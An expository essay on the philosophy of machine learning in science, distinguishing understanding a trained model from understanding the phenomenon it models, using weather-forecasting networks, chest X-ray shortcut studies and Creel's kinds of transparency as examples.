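# Understanding a Trained Model and Understanding the Phenomenon It Models

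## What are the two things a scientist might understand?

A trained model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, using internal numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to data. Scientists train such models to forecast the weather, predict the shape of a protein or anticipate a judge's decision. A scientist with a model that works well can ask how it computes its output, and can also ask why the weather, the protein or the judge behaves that way. The two questions are easy to confuse because the model is about the phenomenon and because, in older sciences, answering one often answered the other. Someone who understood Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, could also explain why the planets move as they do. With a trained model, a scientist can answer one question without being able to answer the other, and philosophers and scientists disagree about how separate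 the two answers are.

Weather forecasting is a convenient example because forecasters now have both programs that solve physical equations and neural networks trained on past weather. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) say the networks outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures of skill, with a small fraction of the computation. Forecasting centres are beginning to adopt them, according to *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026).

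### From the storm to the forecast

Suppose a thunderstorm breaks over a city. The storm is the phenomenon, what a scientist wants to understand in the world. The data are records of the storm's temperatures, pressures, winds and humidity at points on a grid. The philosopher Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, uses a thunderstorm to show how much the data differ from the phenomenon. A forecasting program typically puts out lists of numbers. The storm is a pattern in those numbers, and many different lists would contain it. Even with a perfect list, somebody still has to infer from the numbers that a storm occurred.

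Weather networks usually train on about 40 years of reanalysis rather than on raw instrument readings. A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that a forecasting centre makes by running a physics-based model and continually correcting it with observations. The model behind ERA5, a widely used reanalysis, has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, so it represents anything much smaller, such as a single cloud, only through approximate formulas. The networks also train on only some of ERA5's variables, usually at intervals of 6 to 24 hours.

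The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and returns the state a little later:

x(t + Δt) = f(x(t); θ)

Here x(t) is the three-dimensional state of the global atmosphere at time t, Δt is the time step, and θ are the network's parameters. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each output back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast with six-hour steps takes forty passes through the network.

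Most of the parameters are weights. A network consists of layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. During training, the program predicts a known state from the state before it, measures the error (often the average squared difference) and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, note that a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, far too many for anyone to keep track of. They add that such models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. A weather network's inputs and outputs are labelled as physical quantities, but nobody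 has assigned any of the weights in between to humidity or the strength of a front.

Training produces a learned function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network actually computes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues have evidence that even an excellent forecasting model's learned function does not copy the regularity in the atmosphere.

They first swapped inputs and outputs in the training data, so that an otherwise identical network learned to compute yesterday's weather from today's. This should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing wipe out traces of earlier states, and when a computer runs equations of this kind backwards, small errors explode. The backward network nonetheless stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, against 9.1 days into the future for its forward twin. ("Skilful" means here that predicted and actual departures from normal conditions have a correlation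 above 0.6.)

They also looked for the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the real atmosphere. In physics-based models, the tiniest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the usual weather networks, they grow far more slowly, and at the same rate whatever their size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) likewise reports that in four recent AI weather models, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the rapid early growth is too weak.

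Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities, and the networks' accuracy, to what the training data leave out. Their cleanest test used Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast those variables well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the fast error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The published Pangu-Weather networks fit the pattern. The version with a 24-hour step stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with a 1-hour step shows something closer to the butterfly effect and stays skilful for only 2.0 days. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each adds error. In Lorenz 96, however, shortening the step made little difference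 when the fast variables were missing.

A learned function can therefore forecast well partly because it differs from the atmosphere. Someone who worked out exactly how the 24-hour network computes its output would find that a tiny disturbance stays tiny for days in the network, but would be wrong to conclude that the same is true in the atmosphere.

### Understanding of a model and understanding with one

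Understanding a trained model means knowing how it produces its outputs and why it succeeds or fails. Researchers have some of this understanding for weather networks. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* describes work by MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) on GraphCast, a leading forecasting network. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents GraphCast's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correlated with tropical cyclones, others with the seasons or with day and night. When the researchers altered a cyclone feature, the hurricanes in the forecast changed coherently. This shows something about what GraphCast's forecasts depend on, but it does not explain why hurricanes strengthen. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* also warns that such features may vary with the network's architecture,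 which would make them poor candidates for stable scientific variables.

Understanding with a model is understanding a phenomenon by using a model of it. A meteorologist might raise the sea-surface temperature in the input, run the network again and compare the storms. She can do this without examining the network's internals, but she needs some reason to think that the network responds to warmer water as the atmosphere would, and it may not. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that Rasp and colleagues trained in 2018 to replace part of a climate model. The network lost its accuracy when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, beyond the temperatures in its training data.

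Philosophers have different names for this distinction. Srećković and colleagues, whom Buijsman and Durán discuss, distinguish a process explanation, which accounts for how a model reached a prediction, from a phenomenon explanation, which accounts for the thing predicted. Henk de Regt had earlier drawn a similar distinction for scientific theories. For him, understanding a theory means being able to use it. Understanding a phenomenon requires understanding some theory, because it means having an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory. The explanation must also fit the observations and be free of contradiction. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations.

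A review of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story could also fit the data and be consistent. But the test of intelligibility is useful to apply to a network. An experienced forecaster can often predict roughly what a weather network will output before anyone runs it. She relies on her knowledge of weather, though, and could not do this from the weights alone.

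Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, separates understanding a theory from understanding the world more sharply. Strevens argues that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Having "understanding with" a theory means being able to use it to explain a range of phenomena, with explanations that would be correct if the theory were true. The example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Historians of science understand the phlogiston theory well, but the phlogiston theorists did not understand combustion well, because their explanation of it was false. The word "with" can mislead here, because a person who has understanding with a theory in Strevens's sense understands the theory, while a meteorologist who gains understanding with a trained model understands something about storms.

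A meteorologist may understand storms in two ways. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case, such as why a storm broke out where it did. Beisbart, condensing several accounts, says this requires a person to have a largely correct explanation, accept it for good reasons and be able to use it, for example to infer what would have happened under slightly different conditions. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are related. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, describes it as grasping an accurate and fairly complete model of what depends on what, and argues that a person can have it without an explanation. A meteorologist who knows how storms vary with moisture, wind and season has some objectual understanding of them, even if she cannot explain this afternoon's storm.

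### The same gap before neural networks

Scientists were running programs they could not follow long before they trained networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition of opacity that most later writers use. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if a being of that kind could never know them all. Opacity therefore depends on who is trying to understand the process, and so does what counts as relevant, since one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another would skip. Humphreys was writing about simulations, in which a computer performs too many operations, too quickly, for any human to examine and justify each one. He held that there was nothing like this in theoretical science before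 the 1940s. Later work distinguishes between knowing the algorithm, knowing the program that carries it out and knowing a particular run.

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate scientist Isaac Held observed that his field includes as much as it can in the comprehensive models it uses for simulation, but simplifies to gain understanding. The comprehensive models kept improving, yet climate scientists did not understand them "as dynamical systems in their own right". Testing the components separately helped only partly. Modellers could check the code for radiation under clear skies against detailed calculations, but they had little agreement on how to represent moist convection, the rising of damp air that builds storm clouds. Held called their work on convection tinkering, though he did not mean it as an insult.

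Held's remedy was a hierarchy of models, from simple to elaborate, in which researchers add or remove one source of complexity and see what changes. Biologists, he remarked, get such a hierarchy from nature, in bacteria, fruit flies and mice. One possible level for climate science was an idealised atmosphere by Frierson and colleagues that kept the heat released by condensing water but dropped the effects of vapour and cloud on radiation. It produced different patterns of tropical rain with each of three convection schemes, and it is simple enough that a researcher has some hope of finding out why. If modellers knew which aspect of a convection scheme exaggerates a second band of rain in the eastern Pacific, they could correct the scheme with less trial and error.

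Held expected one hierarchy of models to yield understanding of both the climate and the comprehensive models. This is a reasonable hope for simulations, because a simulation shares its physics with the simpler models in its hierarchy. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Erfani, 2026) recounts that Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed in 1904 forecasting the weather by starting from the present state of the atmosphere and stepping the physical laws forward in time. Conventional programs still do this, using equations for wind, temperature and moisture derived from laws such as Newton's second law and the first law of thermodynamics. The builders of these programs know what they assumed about air, even though nobody can follow every multiplication.

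People can train a network while assuming far less. Beisbart's example is a set of 32 networks by Weyn and colleagues (2021). Each network received global data on four variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground, at two earlier times, along with some information on topography and sunlight. It then predicted the same variables for the next two time steps. Weyn and colleagues used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather, yet the combined forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

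Beisbart shows the contrast by treating a forecast as an argument. A simulation's premises include the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids in general and figure in explanations far from meteorology. For a network, the only premise anyone can write down without further study is that the atmosphere behaves according to the learned function. In a simulation, Humphreys's opacity covers only the long derivation from assumptions that the builders chose, but in a network it covers the assumptions too.

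The contrast is one of degree. Conventional models contain empirical formulas for processes that are too small or too computationally demanding to calculate from first principles. Erfani points out that the networks inherit their datasets, their forecasting targets and the idea of stepping a state forward in time from conventional forecasting. The reanalysis they train on also incorporates a good deal of physics. But training rewards a network for reproducing that dataset, and does so, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) puts it, "without regard to prior physical knowledge".

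### What scientists want from an explained model

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, uses the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes to say why anyone would want to explain a network that already forecasts well. A warbler flies south on a particular August day because a cold air mass has arrived (a proximate cause) and because it would find no food in winter (an ultimate cause). Boge applies the distinction to aims. People who use techniques for explaining trained models all have the proximate aim of making some aspect of a model clear to somebody, but their ultimate aim depends on the setting. In a hospital, it may be to win patients' consent to the most reliable treatment. In a dispute over an automated hiring system, it is to settle who bears responsibility. In science, Boge argues, it is to understand phenomena,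 except where machine learning is itself the object of study.

Weather networks are used in more than one of these settings. A forecasting centre inspects its network for faults because it wants dependable warnings, while a researcher may inspect the same network in the hope of learning about hurricanes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* gives both trust in operational use and the chance of scientific discoveries as motives. Boge grants that scientists sometimes want only a prediction or a check on reliability, but maintains that even then they ultimately want to use reliable predictions to understand the phenomena. This claim is more convincing for a research programme than for the daily forecast.

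Alexander Bird objects to the premise that science aims at understanding, holding that it aims at knowledge instead. Boge replies that knowledge may be a proximate aim, which people value because it promotes understanding, but someone who values knowledge for its own sake need not accept this. The distinction between understanding the model and understanding the phenomenon holds on either view, because a person can know a great deal about a network and little about the atmosphere.

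If explaining a model is a step towards understanding the phenomenon it models, can scientists understand the phenomenon without that step? The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks they often can, provided they have evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Another question is whether scientists can explain the model without already understanding the phenomenon. Someone who labels a feature in GraphCast "tropical cyclone", for example, must be able to recognize a tropical cyclone.

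## What can be made transparent in a trained model, and for which aims?

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that a program can be opaque in one respect and transparent in another, and that scientists can often get the kind of transparency they need for a particular job even when they cannot get all of it. She starts with the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. A proposal to let deep neural networks do some of the sorting alarmed some physicists, because nobody would be able to reconstruct why the program kept one collision and discarded another. Humphreys had recommended treating programs that nobody can follow as black boxes and improving them by trial and error, but Creel thinks this gives up on transparency too early.

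Creel examines what remains hidden from skilled people who have full access to the program. She sets aside opacity that comes from trade secrets or from people's lack of training.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. An algorithm is an abstract mathematical object that programmers can implement in many languages and in many ways, so a person can know the algorithm without knowing the code.

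Creel takes her main example of functional opacity from a 2010 work on climate models by the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. A climate model combines smaller models of the air, oceans, ice, vegetation and other things, and modellers add more over the years. When the parts do not work together, someone writes a kludge, a local fix that makes the program run but has no basis in theory. A modeller can say that a new formula improves the cloud module because it better describes how raindrops form, but nobody can give that kind of reason for a kludge. A model full of kludges may no longer carry out the algorithm its builders would describe. With functional transparency, a modeller could tell whether a strange pattern in the output follows from the model's physics or is an artefact of how the program works.

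Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. It requires understanding how the parts of the program work together to produce the result, as well as being able to read each line. Creel's example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe. Its scientists implemented the same mathematical model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran. When they compared the results, they found coding errors unknown to other cosmologists. They also had to check numerical details, such as the accuracy of integration, before the two sets of results agreed.

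The scientists in this case knew the algorithm, but the code implemented it incorrectly. Structural transparency would let a scientist trace such a mistake to the part of the program responsible. Structural opacity can hide these mistakes, though a good test can sometimes expose them. The scientists discovered the errors by comparing outputs, which does not require understanding either program's structure.

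Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one particular run of a program, including the hardware and the input data. Astronomers send telescopes up on balloons to measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, powerful cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. The output can then be wrong even if the algorithm and code are correct. Astronomers therefore use circuits that are less susceptible to flips and can detect and repair those that occur. To find such an error afterwards, they need to know the state of the hardware and the stored data during that run.

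Run transparency in Creel's broad sense also includes knowing how people collected the data and what problems it has. Some American courts use computer-generated scores for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, and these scores often draw on the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the scores will be biased, and nobody could discover this from the algorithm or the code alone.

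### Does one kind of transparency bring the others?

Creel argues that a person can have any of the three forms of transparency without the other two. Humphreys had hoped for more from a transparent model, which he described as one that scientists can break down into steps, each acceptable by itself and in combination with the rest. He expected this breakdown to give them an explicit algorithm.

Creel answers that a breakdown into steps is too easy to get. Programmers can always trace the path a program took, and most modern code is already divided into functions that each do one job. Suppose a computer has proved a theorem by checking thousands of cases, and a mathematician prints out every step. Reading the printout might take longer than a lifetime, and even a reader who finished it might not see how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result.

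The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter test, which requires that a person be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel objects that one path through a program may be easy to follow when the rest is not. For instance, anyone can trace an input that immediately produces an error message without learning much about the program.

Lenhard and Winsberg instead held that scientists understand a climate model when they can say how much each component contributes to its successes and failures, and they thought this impossible for some complex models. Creel replied with the example of Ray Fair's 1978 model of American presidential elections, in which a strong economy leads to victory for the party in power. Political scientists can attribute the model's success to its economic component, but many find it unsatisfying because it does not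 explain why the economy has this effect.

This example does not establish her point. Fair's model is a statistical equation that anyone with some training can read, so its algorithm is about as transparent as an algorithm can be. Fair's readers understand the model but lack an explanation of the phenomenon, which is how voters behave. That gap is different from the one between two kinds of transparency.

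Creel's other cases support her argument better. The cosmologists knew their algorithm but not everything about the code, and an astronomer could know both and still miss a flipped bit. Neural networks are the opposite of the cosmologists' case, because people can inspect every part of the program and still not know what algorithm it carries out.

### The algorithm that training produces

A trained model involves two algorithms. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters during training. Its simplest version fits on one line:

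θ ← θ − η ∇E(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and E(θ) for the average error on the training data. The gradient ∇E(θ) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the small number η sets the size of each step. People chose this procedure and know what it is.

The learned algorithm is the procedure the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Nobody chose it, and usually nobody can state it except by listing the weights. In a footnote, Creel applies "functional transparency" to both the learning algorithm and the learned one, and encourages others to subdivide her categories where that makes them more precise. This subdivision is essential for trained models, because scientists who are said to "know the algorithm" usually know only the learning algorithm.

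A short summary can explain what a very small network does, but large networks lack such a summary. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs that can be 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. Knowing that the network with the 1.5 threshold computes AND, a person can predict its output for any input and explain why it gives that output.

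A patient person with a deep network's weights and an image could in principle calculate every unit's response and the resulting classification. She would still not know why the network classifies images correctly or how much each unit contributed.

Researchers have recovered complete learned algorithms in some small networks. *The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM*, an essay posted on an internet forum, argues that machine learning should treat such networks as biologists treat peas and mice. If a researcher trains a small network to compute a known logical formula, she can sometimes trace the whole learned computation and check whether it follows the formula's structure or uses some trick. This check requires knowing the formula in advance, and a scientist who trains a network on storms or tumours generally has no such formula.

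### LIME, dumbbells and probes

Most methods for explaining large networks give a partial view of the learned algorithm. Creel discusses two of them in detail. The first is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Suppose a network has diagnosed a patient with flu. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for instance by removing a symptom, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies that are closest to the original record:

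f(z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ, for z near x

Here f is the network's output, x is the patient's record and z is an altered copy. Each zᵢ is 1 if the copy includes item i, such as a headache, and 0 if it does not. LIME keeps only a few items, so the doctor receives a short list. For example, sneezing and a headache might count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue might count against it.

Creel classes LIME's explanations as a type of functional transparency because they show which features mattered for one decision. She acknowledges that the network never builds a linear formula or a list of symptoms. But she defines functional transparency as knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and many different algorithms could behave the same way on records similar to one patient's, so the label is generous. LIME describes a small region of the learned function, not how the network computes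 it. This description can still expose an artefact. A doctor who saw toe injuries listed as a sign of short-sightedness, to use Creel's example, would have good reason to investigate.

The description may also be wrong. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, collects evidence against methods that explain single predictions. Kindermans and colleagues added the same constant to all the input data. This did not affect the model's performance, but several methods then credited the wrong features. Slack and colleagues showed that adversaries can manipulate explanations from LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs.

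Páez recommends at least combining such methods with global surrogate models. A global surrogate is a simpler model M, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate the original model f across its whole range, so that M(x) ≈ f(x). A surrogate gives users a general idea of what the original model does. However, a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree, and a surrogate that is easy to understand is often less accurate than the original.

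Creel's second method is feature visualisation, which shows what kind of image a network associates with a label. Google researchers started with an image of random noise and altered it step by step to make the network more likely to give it a particular label, such as "dumbbell". In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka reported that the resulting dumbbell pictures included pieces of arms attached to the dumbbells. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

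The visualisations showed what raises the network's score for "dumbbell" in general. This is partial knowledge of the learned algorithm, so it belongs under functional transparency. Creel says that visualisation increased run transparency here because it revealed something about the training data, but this does not fit well with her definition of run transparency as knowledge of one particular run.

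Her classification makes more sense if the run is the training run, whose input data were the photographs. The pictures are then indirect evidence about that run, as the researchers acknowledged with their "maybe". Somebody would have to look through the training set to find out what it contained. In practice, an engineer needs to know about the learned algorithm to tell whether the network will miss a dumbbell lying on the floor, but needs to know about the training data to explain how the network came to depend on arms.

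Creel also points out that calling the arms an artefact was a choice. Arms helped the network classify photographs correctly, and people make dumbbells for lifting. Her example shows that people need some idea of what the network should respond to before they can call anything a fault.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's units, weights and internal activity to work out which computation it performs and which parts perform it. In Creel's terms, they want both functional and structural transparency of the learned algorithm. In the experiment on the weather network GraphCast, researchers altered an internal feature linked to cyclones and saw the forecast hurricanes change. This provided a little of both kinds of transparency, because it identified a component and showed that the output depended on it, but most of the algorithm remained unknown.

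Work on medical networks shows how much weaker the evidence is without such an intervention. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image-processing part. Each probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict, from the network's internal activity at one depth, whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier can do well by detecting the drain. The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 stages of the network and then rose. Among patients without a collapsed lung, it was higher when the image contained a drain. This matches earlier experiments with artificial images, in which networks picked up small, localised clues in their later layers.

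Pedersen and colleagues describe these only as signs of shortcuts. This caution is justified, because when they inspected five images labelled as having no drain, three had one. A probe is also a separate trained model, so it can show that information about drains is available at a certain depth, but not that MedCLIP uses this information for its outputs.

### Finding and repairing shortcuts in chest X-rays

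A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Many of the best-studied examples come from chest X-rays. In 2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reported on networks trained with images from two American hospital systems. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). The networks reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third. A trivial model that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system reached 0.861 on the first test. Much of the networks' performance on that test could therefore have come from recognising where an image was taken.

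The COVID-19 pandemic made this problem worse. Many research groups trained networks to detect the disease, often taking positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so a network could get nearly everything right by telling the collections apart. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington investigated such networks in 2021. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that other groups had published instructions for making their models but not the trained models themselves. The three researchers therefore built a representative model and varied it to produce hundreds of networks, then tested them on thousands of X-rays.

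The networks did well on images held back from the original dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset used to represent new hospitals, according to the researchers' department, the Allen School (2021). The team then trained networks on the second dataset, which came from a single region and seemed less likely to contain such clues. These networks also did worse on outside images.

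The tests revealed a problem but not its cause, so the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also altered the X-rays to see how the classifications changed. They used generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse, and the altered images usually fooled the original classifiers. Swapping the text markers between a positive and a negative image also affected the classifications.

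These experiments gave the researchers partial functional transparency, since they knew some of the features the output depended on. To understand why a letter in the corner of an image would predict a disease, they also needed to know how other groups had assembled the data, which is a form of run transparency. Structural transparency played almost no part, and changing the design of the networks made little difference compared with the large effect of better data.

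*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found a similar result in three published COVID-19 models. A clinical review of 500 saliency maps found that they commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy patches in the lungs that are typical of the disease.

Newer models are more accurate, but they still use shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds one chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. Two radiology readers judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers then edited X-rays of people with no sign of disease and ran several leading models on the results. Every model changed its predictions for diseases the program had not added. Even Ark+, the model least prone to this, raised its predictions for the other diseases by 20 to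 58 percentile points when the program added a lung mass.

Some of these increases may be correct. The program often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked for something else, so a model that then reported an enlarged heart may have been right. But changes appeared for all the diseases tested, including in pairs of diseases with no obvious medical connection, such as fluid in the lungs and a hernia.

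Cooke and colleagues also used the edited images for repair, by training a model on real and edited X-rays together. Its AUC improved by 3 to 19 per cent in internal tests and, for five of the six diseases, by 1 to 11 per cent in external tests. The edited images each had only one added disease, however, and training on them made the model tend to underestimate a disease when another was present. The researchers changed the network's behaviour by changing its training data, as Creel says engineers usually do, without needing to find the faulty weights.

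Other shortcuts are harder to detect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from brain scans exploited the patient's sex and race, even though people could not see these clues in the images. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), researchers hid different parts of medical images, measured how the networks' performance changed, and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. The performance figures showed no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, an eye disease, but *Mask of Truth* warns that a network may depend on the correct region of the eye and still use the wrong feature within it. A saliency map would then highlight the correct region without revealing the error.

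### Relying on a model without opening it

A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction may not need any of this transparency. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a computation they cannot inspect, provided that it is reliable. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. Someone whose machine nearly always makes good coffee has reason to expect that the next cup will be good, whether or not she knows how the machine works. In Durán and Formanek's version, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

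Other writers sometimes reduce this position to the claim that testing is enough, but Durán and Formanek ask for more. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification that the program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation against measurements of the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- the record of earlier successes and failures with the methods used
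- expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself

They also require reasons for thinking that each source is reliable, and say that they cannot answer where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán and Formanek were writing about simulations, and their list does not fully apply to neural networks. Verification compares a program with the mathematical model it is supposed to solve. Engineers can verify the code that trains a network, but they have no separate specification to check the learned algorithm against. They must therefore rely more on validation, the kind of evidence that shortcuts are most likely to corrupt.

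Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the position to machine learning and rejects the idea that predictive accuracy is sufficient. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It reached an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its performance dropped to chance, which they took as evidence that the original result was sound. Durán denies that the network is reliable in the relevant sense, because technical performance is only one indicator. He also considers whether the work makes proper use of scientific concepts and theories, and whether its methods and results withstand debate among researchers. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory gives a reason to expect that it would show in the shape of a face.

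Durán adds that transparency would not have helped Wu and Zhang, because they would have been justifying an output with the same functions that computed it. That is right if the aim is to prove the output correct. But inspecting a model can also give reasons to doubt it. If a saliency map had shown that the network depended on clothing, for example, Wu and Zhang would have had a reason to withdraw their claim.

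The X-ray studies support both sides to some extent. Tests at new hospitals exposed the faulty COVID-19 models without anyone examining how they worked, just as comparing outputs exposed the errors in the cosmology packages. But a test covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes a newer network that distinguishes COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias. Its developers tested it on patients from one independent hospital, of whom only 59 had another viral pneumonia. They did not look for shortcuts and acknowledge that they cannot rule them out. If they knew which features the network used, they could test it at hospitals where those features don't accompany the disease, and a good result there would be much stronger evidence.

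### How the stakes change the standard

How much transparency a scientist needs may also depend on what would happen if she were wrong. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough, and they should demand more where a mistake would do serious harm. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that it affects whether scientists should accept a trained model as explaining something, even if their question and interests stay the same.

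Sullivan divides the problem into two parts. The external part is whether the dependencies in the model also hold in the world. The internal part is whether a method such as a saliency map has correctly identified the dependencies in the model. Since nobody builds the dependencies into a trained network, scientists have to extract them afterwards, and they may extract the wrong ones. Sullivan says that higher stakes raise the standard for both parts, and that the internal part mainly calls for what Creel terms functional transparency. If a more reliable interpretability method takes far more computing time, researchers with a high-stakes model should use it anyway.

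Sullivan mainly contrasts two image classifiers. Esteva and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Wang and Kosinski trained one in 2018 to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs, hoping to support a theory about its hormonal origin. Sullivan demands much stronger evidence for the second, because people have used supposed links between faces and character to justify racism and eugenics, and because gay people face discrimination in much of the world. Saliency maps showed that the second network relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle. It did not depend strongly on face shape, which the theory was about.

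Comparing the two networks does not isolate the effect of the stakes. A missed melanoma can kill, so the first network is also a high-stakes case. The two also differ in how much scientists already knew, since dermatologists had long diagnosed melanoma by its appearance, while the link between faces and sexual orientation was controversial. Sullivan's general argument does not depend on the example, because it requires only that worse consequences justify demanding better evidence. But the argument does not by itself show that the extra evidence must come from inside the model.

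The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stronger conclusion. She argues that because methods for explaining opaque models can mislead, nobody should use such models for high-stakes decisions, and people should choose interpretable models of similar accuracy instead. Sullivan limits her claim to explanation and understanding. Citing Durán and Formanek, she allows that transparency might matter less when a model is used in some high-stakes settings. On that reading, the two positions are compatible. A hospital could be justified in acting on a well-tested network's diagnosis even if a medical researcher was not yet justified in using the same network to explain the disease.

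### Which kind of transparency serves which aim

The table matches Creel's three kinds of transparency with four aims. For a trained model, "functional" refers to the learned algorithm, and "run" covers both the training run and the run that produced a given prediction.

| Aim | Functional | Structural | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding artefacts | Exposes dependence on irrelevant features, such as text markers | Locates coding errors | Exposes corrupted hardware and biased data |
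| Justifying reliance on a prediction | Helps testers choose tests that would reveal a shortcut | Seldom needed if the tests are good | Shows whether this case resembles the tested ones |
| Repairing a system | Shows which behaviour to change | Needed to edit the code or the network directly | Shows which training data to replace or add |
| Explaining a phenomenon | Suggests a dependence to look for in the world | Contributes little by itself | Shows which people, places or conditions the data describe |

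In conventional software, structural transparency matters most for repair, because a programmer has to find the faulty code before she can correct it. With a trained network, engineers can often avoid this search by retraining, but they cannot be sure that retraining will remove only the fault they had in mind. The X-ray model, for example, began to underestimate some diseases after retraining.

Explaining a phenomenon differs from the other three aims. Someone who wants to explain a disease wants to know about patients, whereas someone who wants to find an artefact, rely on a prediction or repair a system wants to know something about the system and how well it works. Creel partly obscures this difference when she argues that scientists need transparency because mechanistic explanations require identifying parts and the causal relations between them. To explain how a virus damages the lungs,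 a scientist must identify the relevant parts of the lungs, which is a separate task from identifying the parts of a program that detects the damage.

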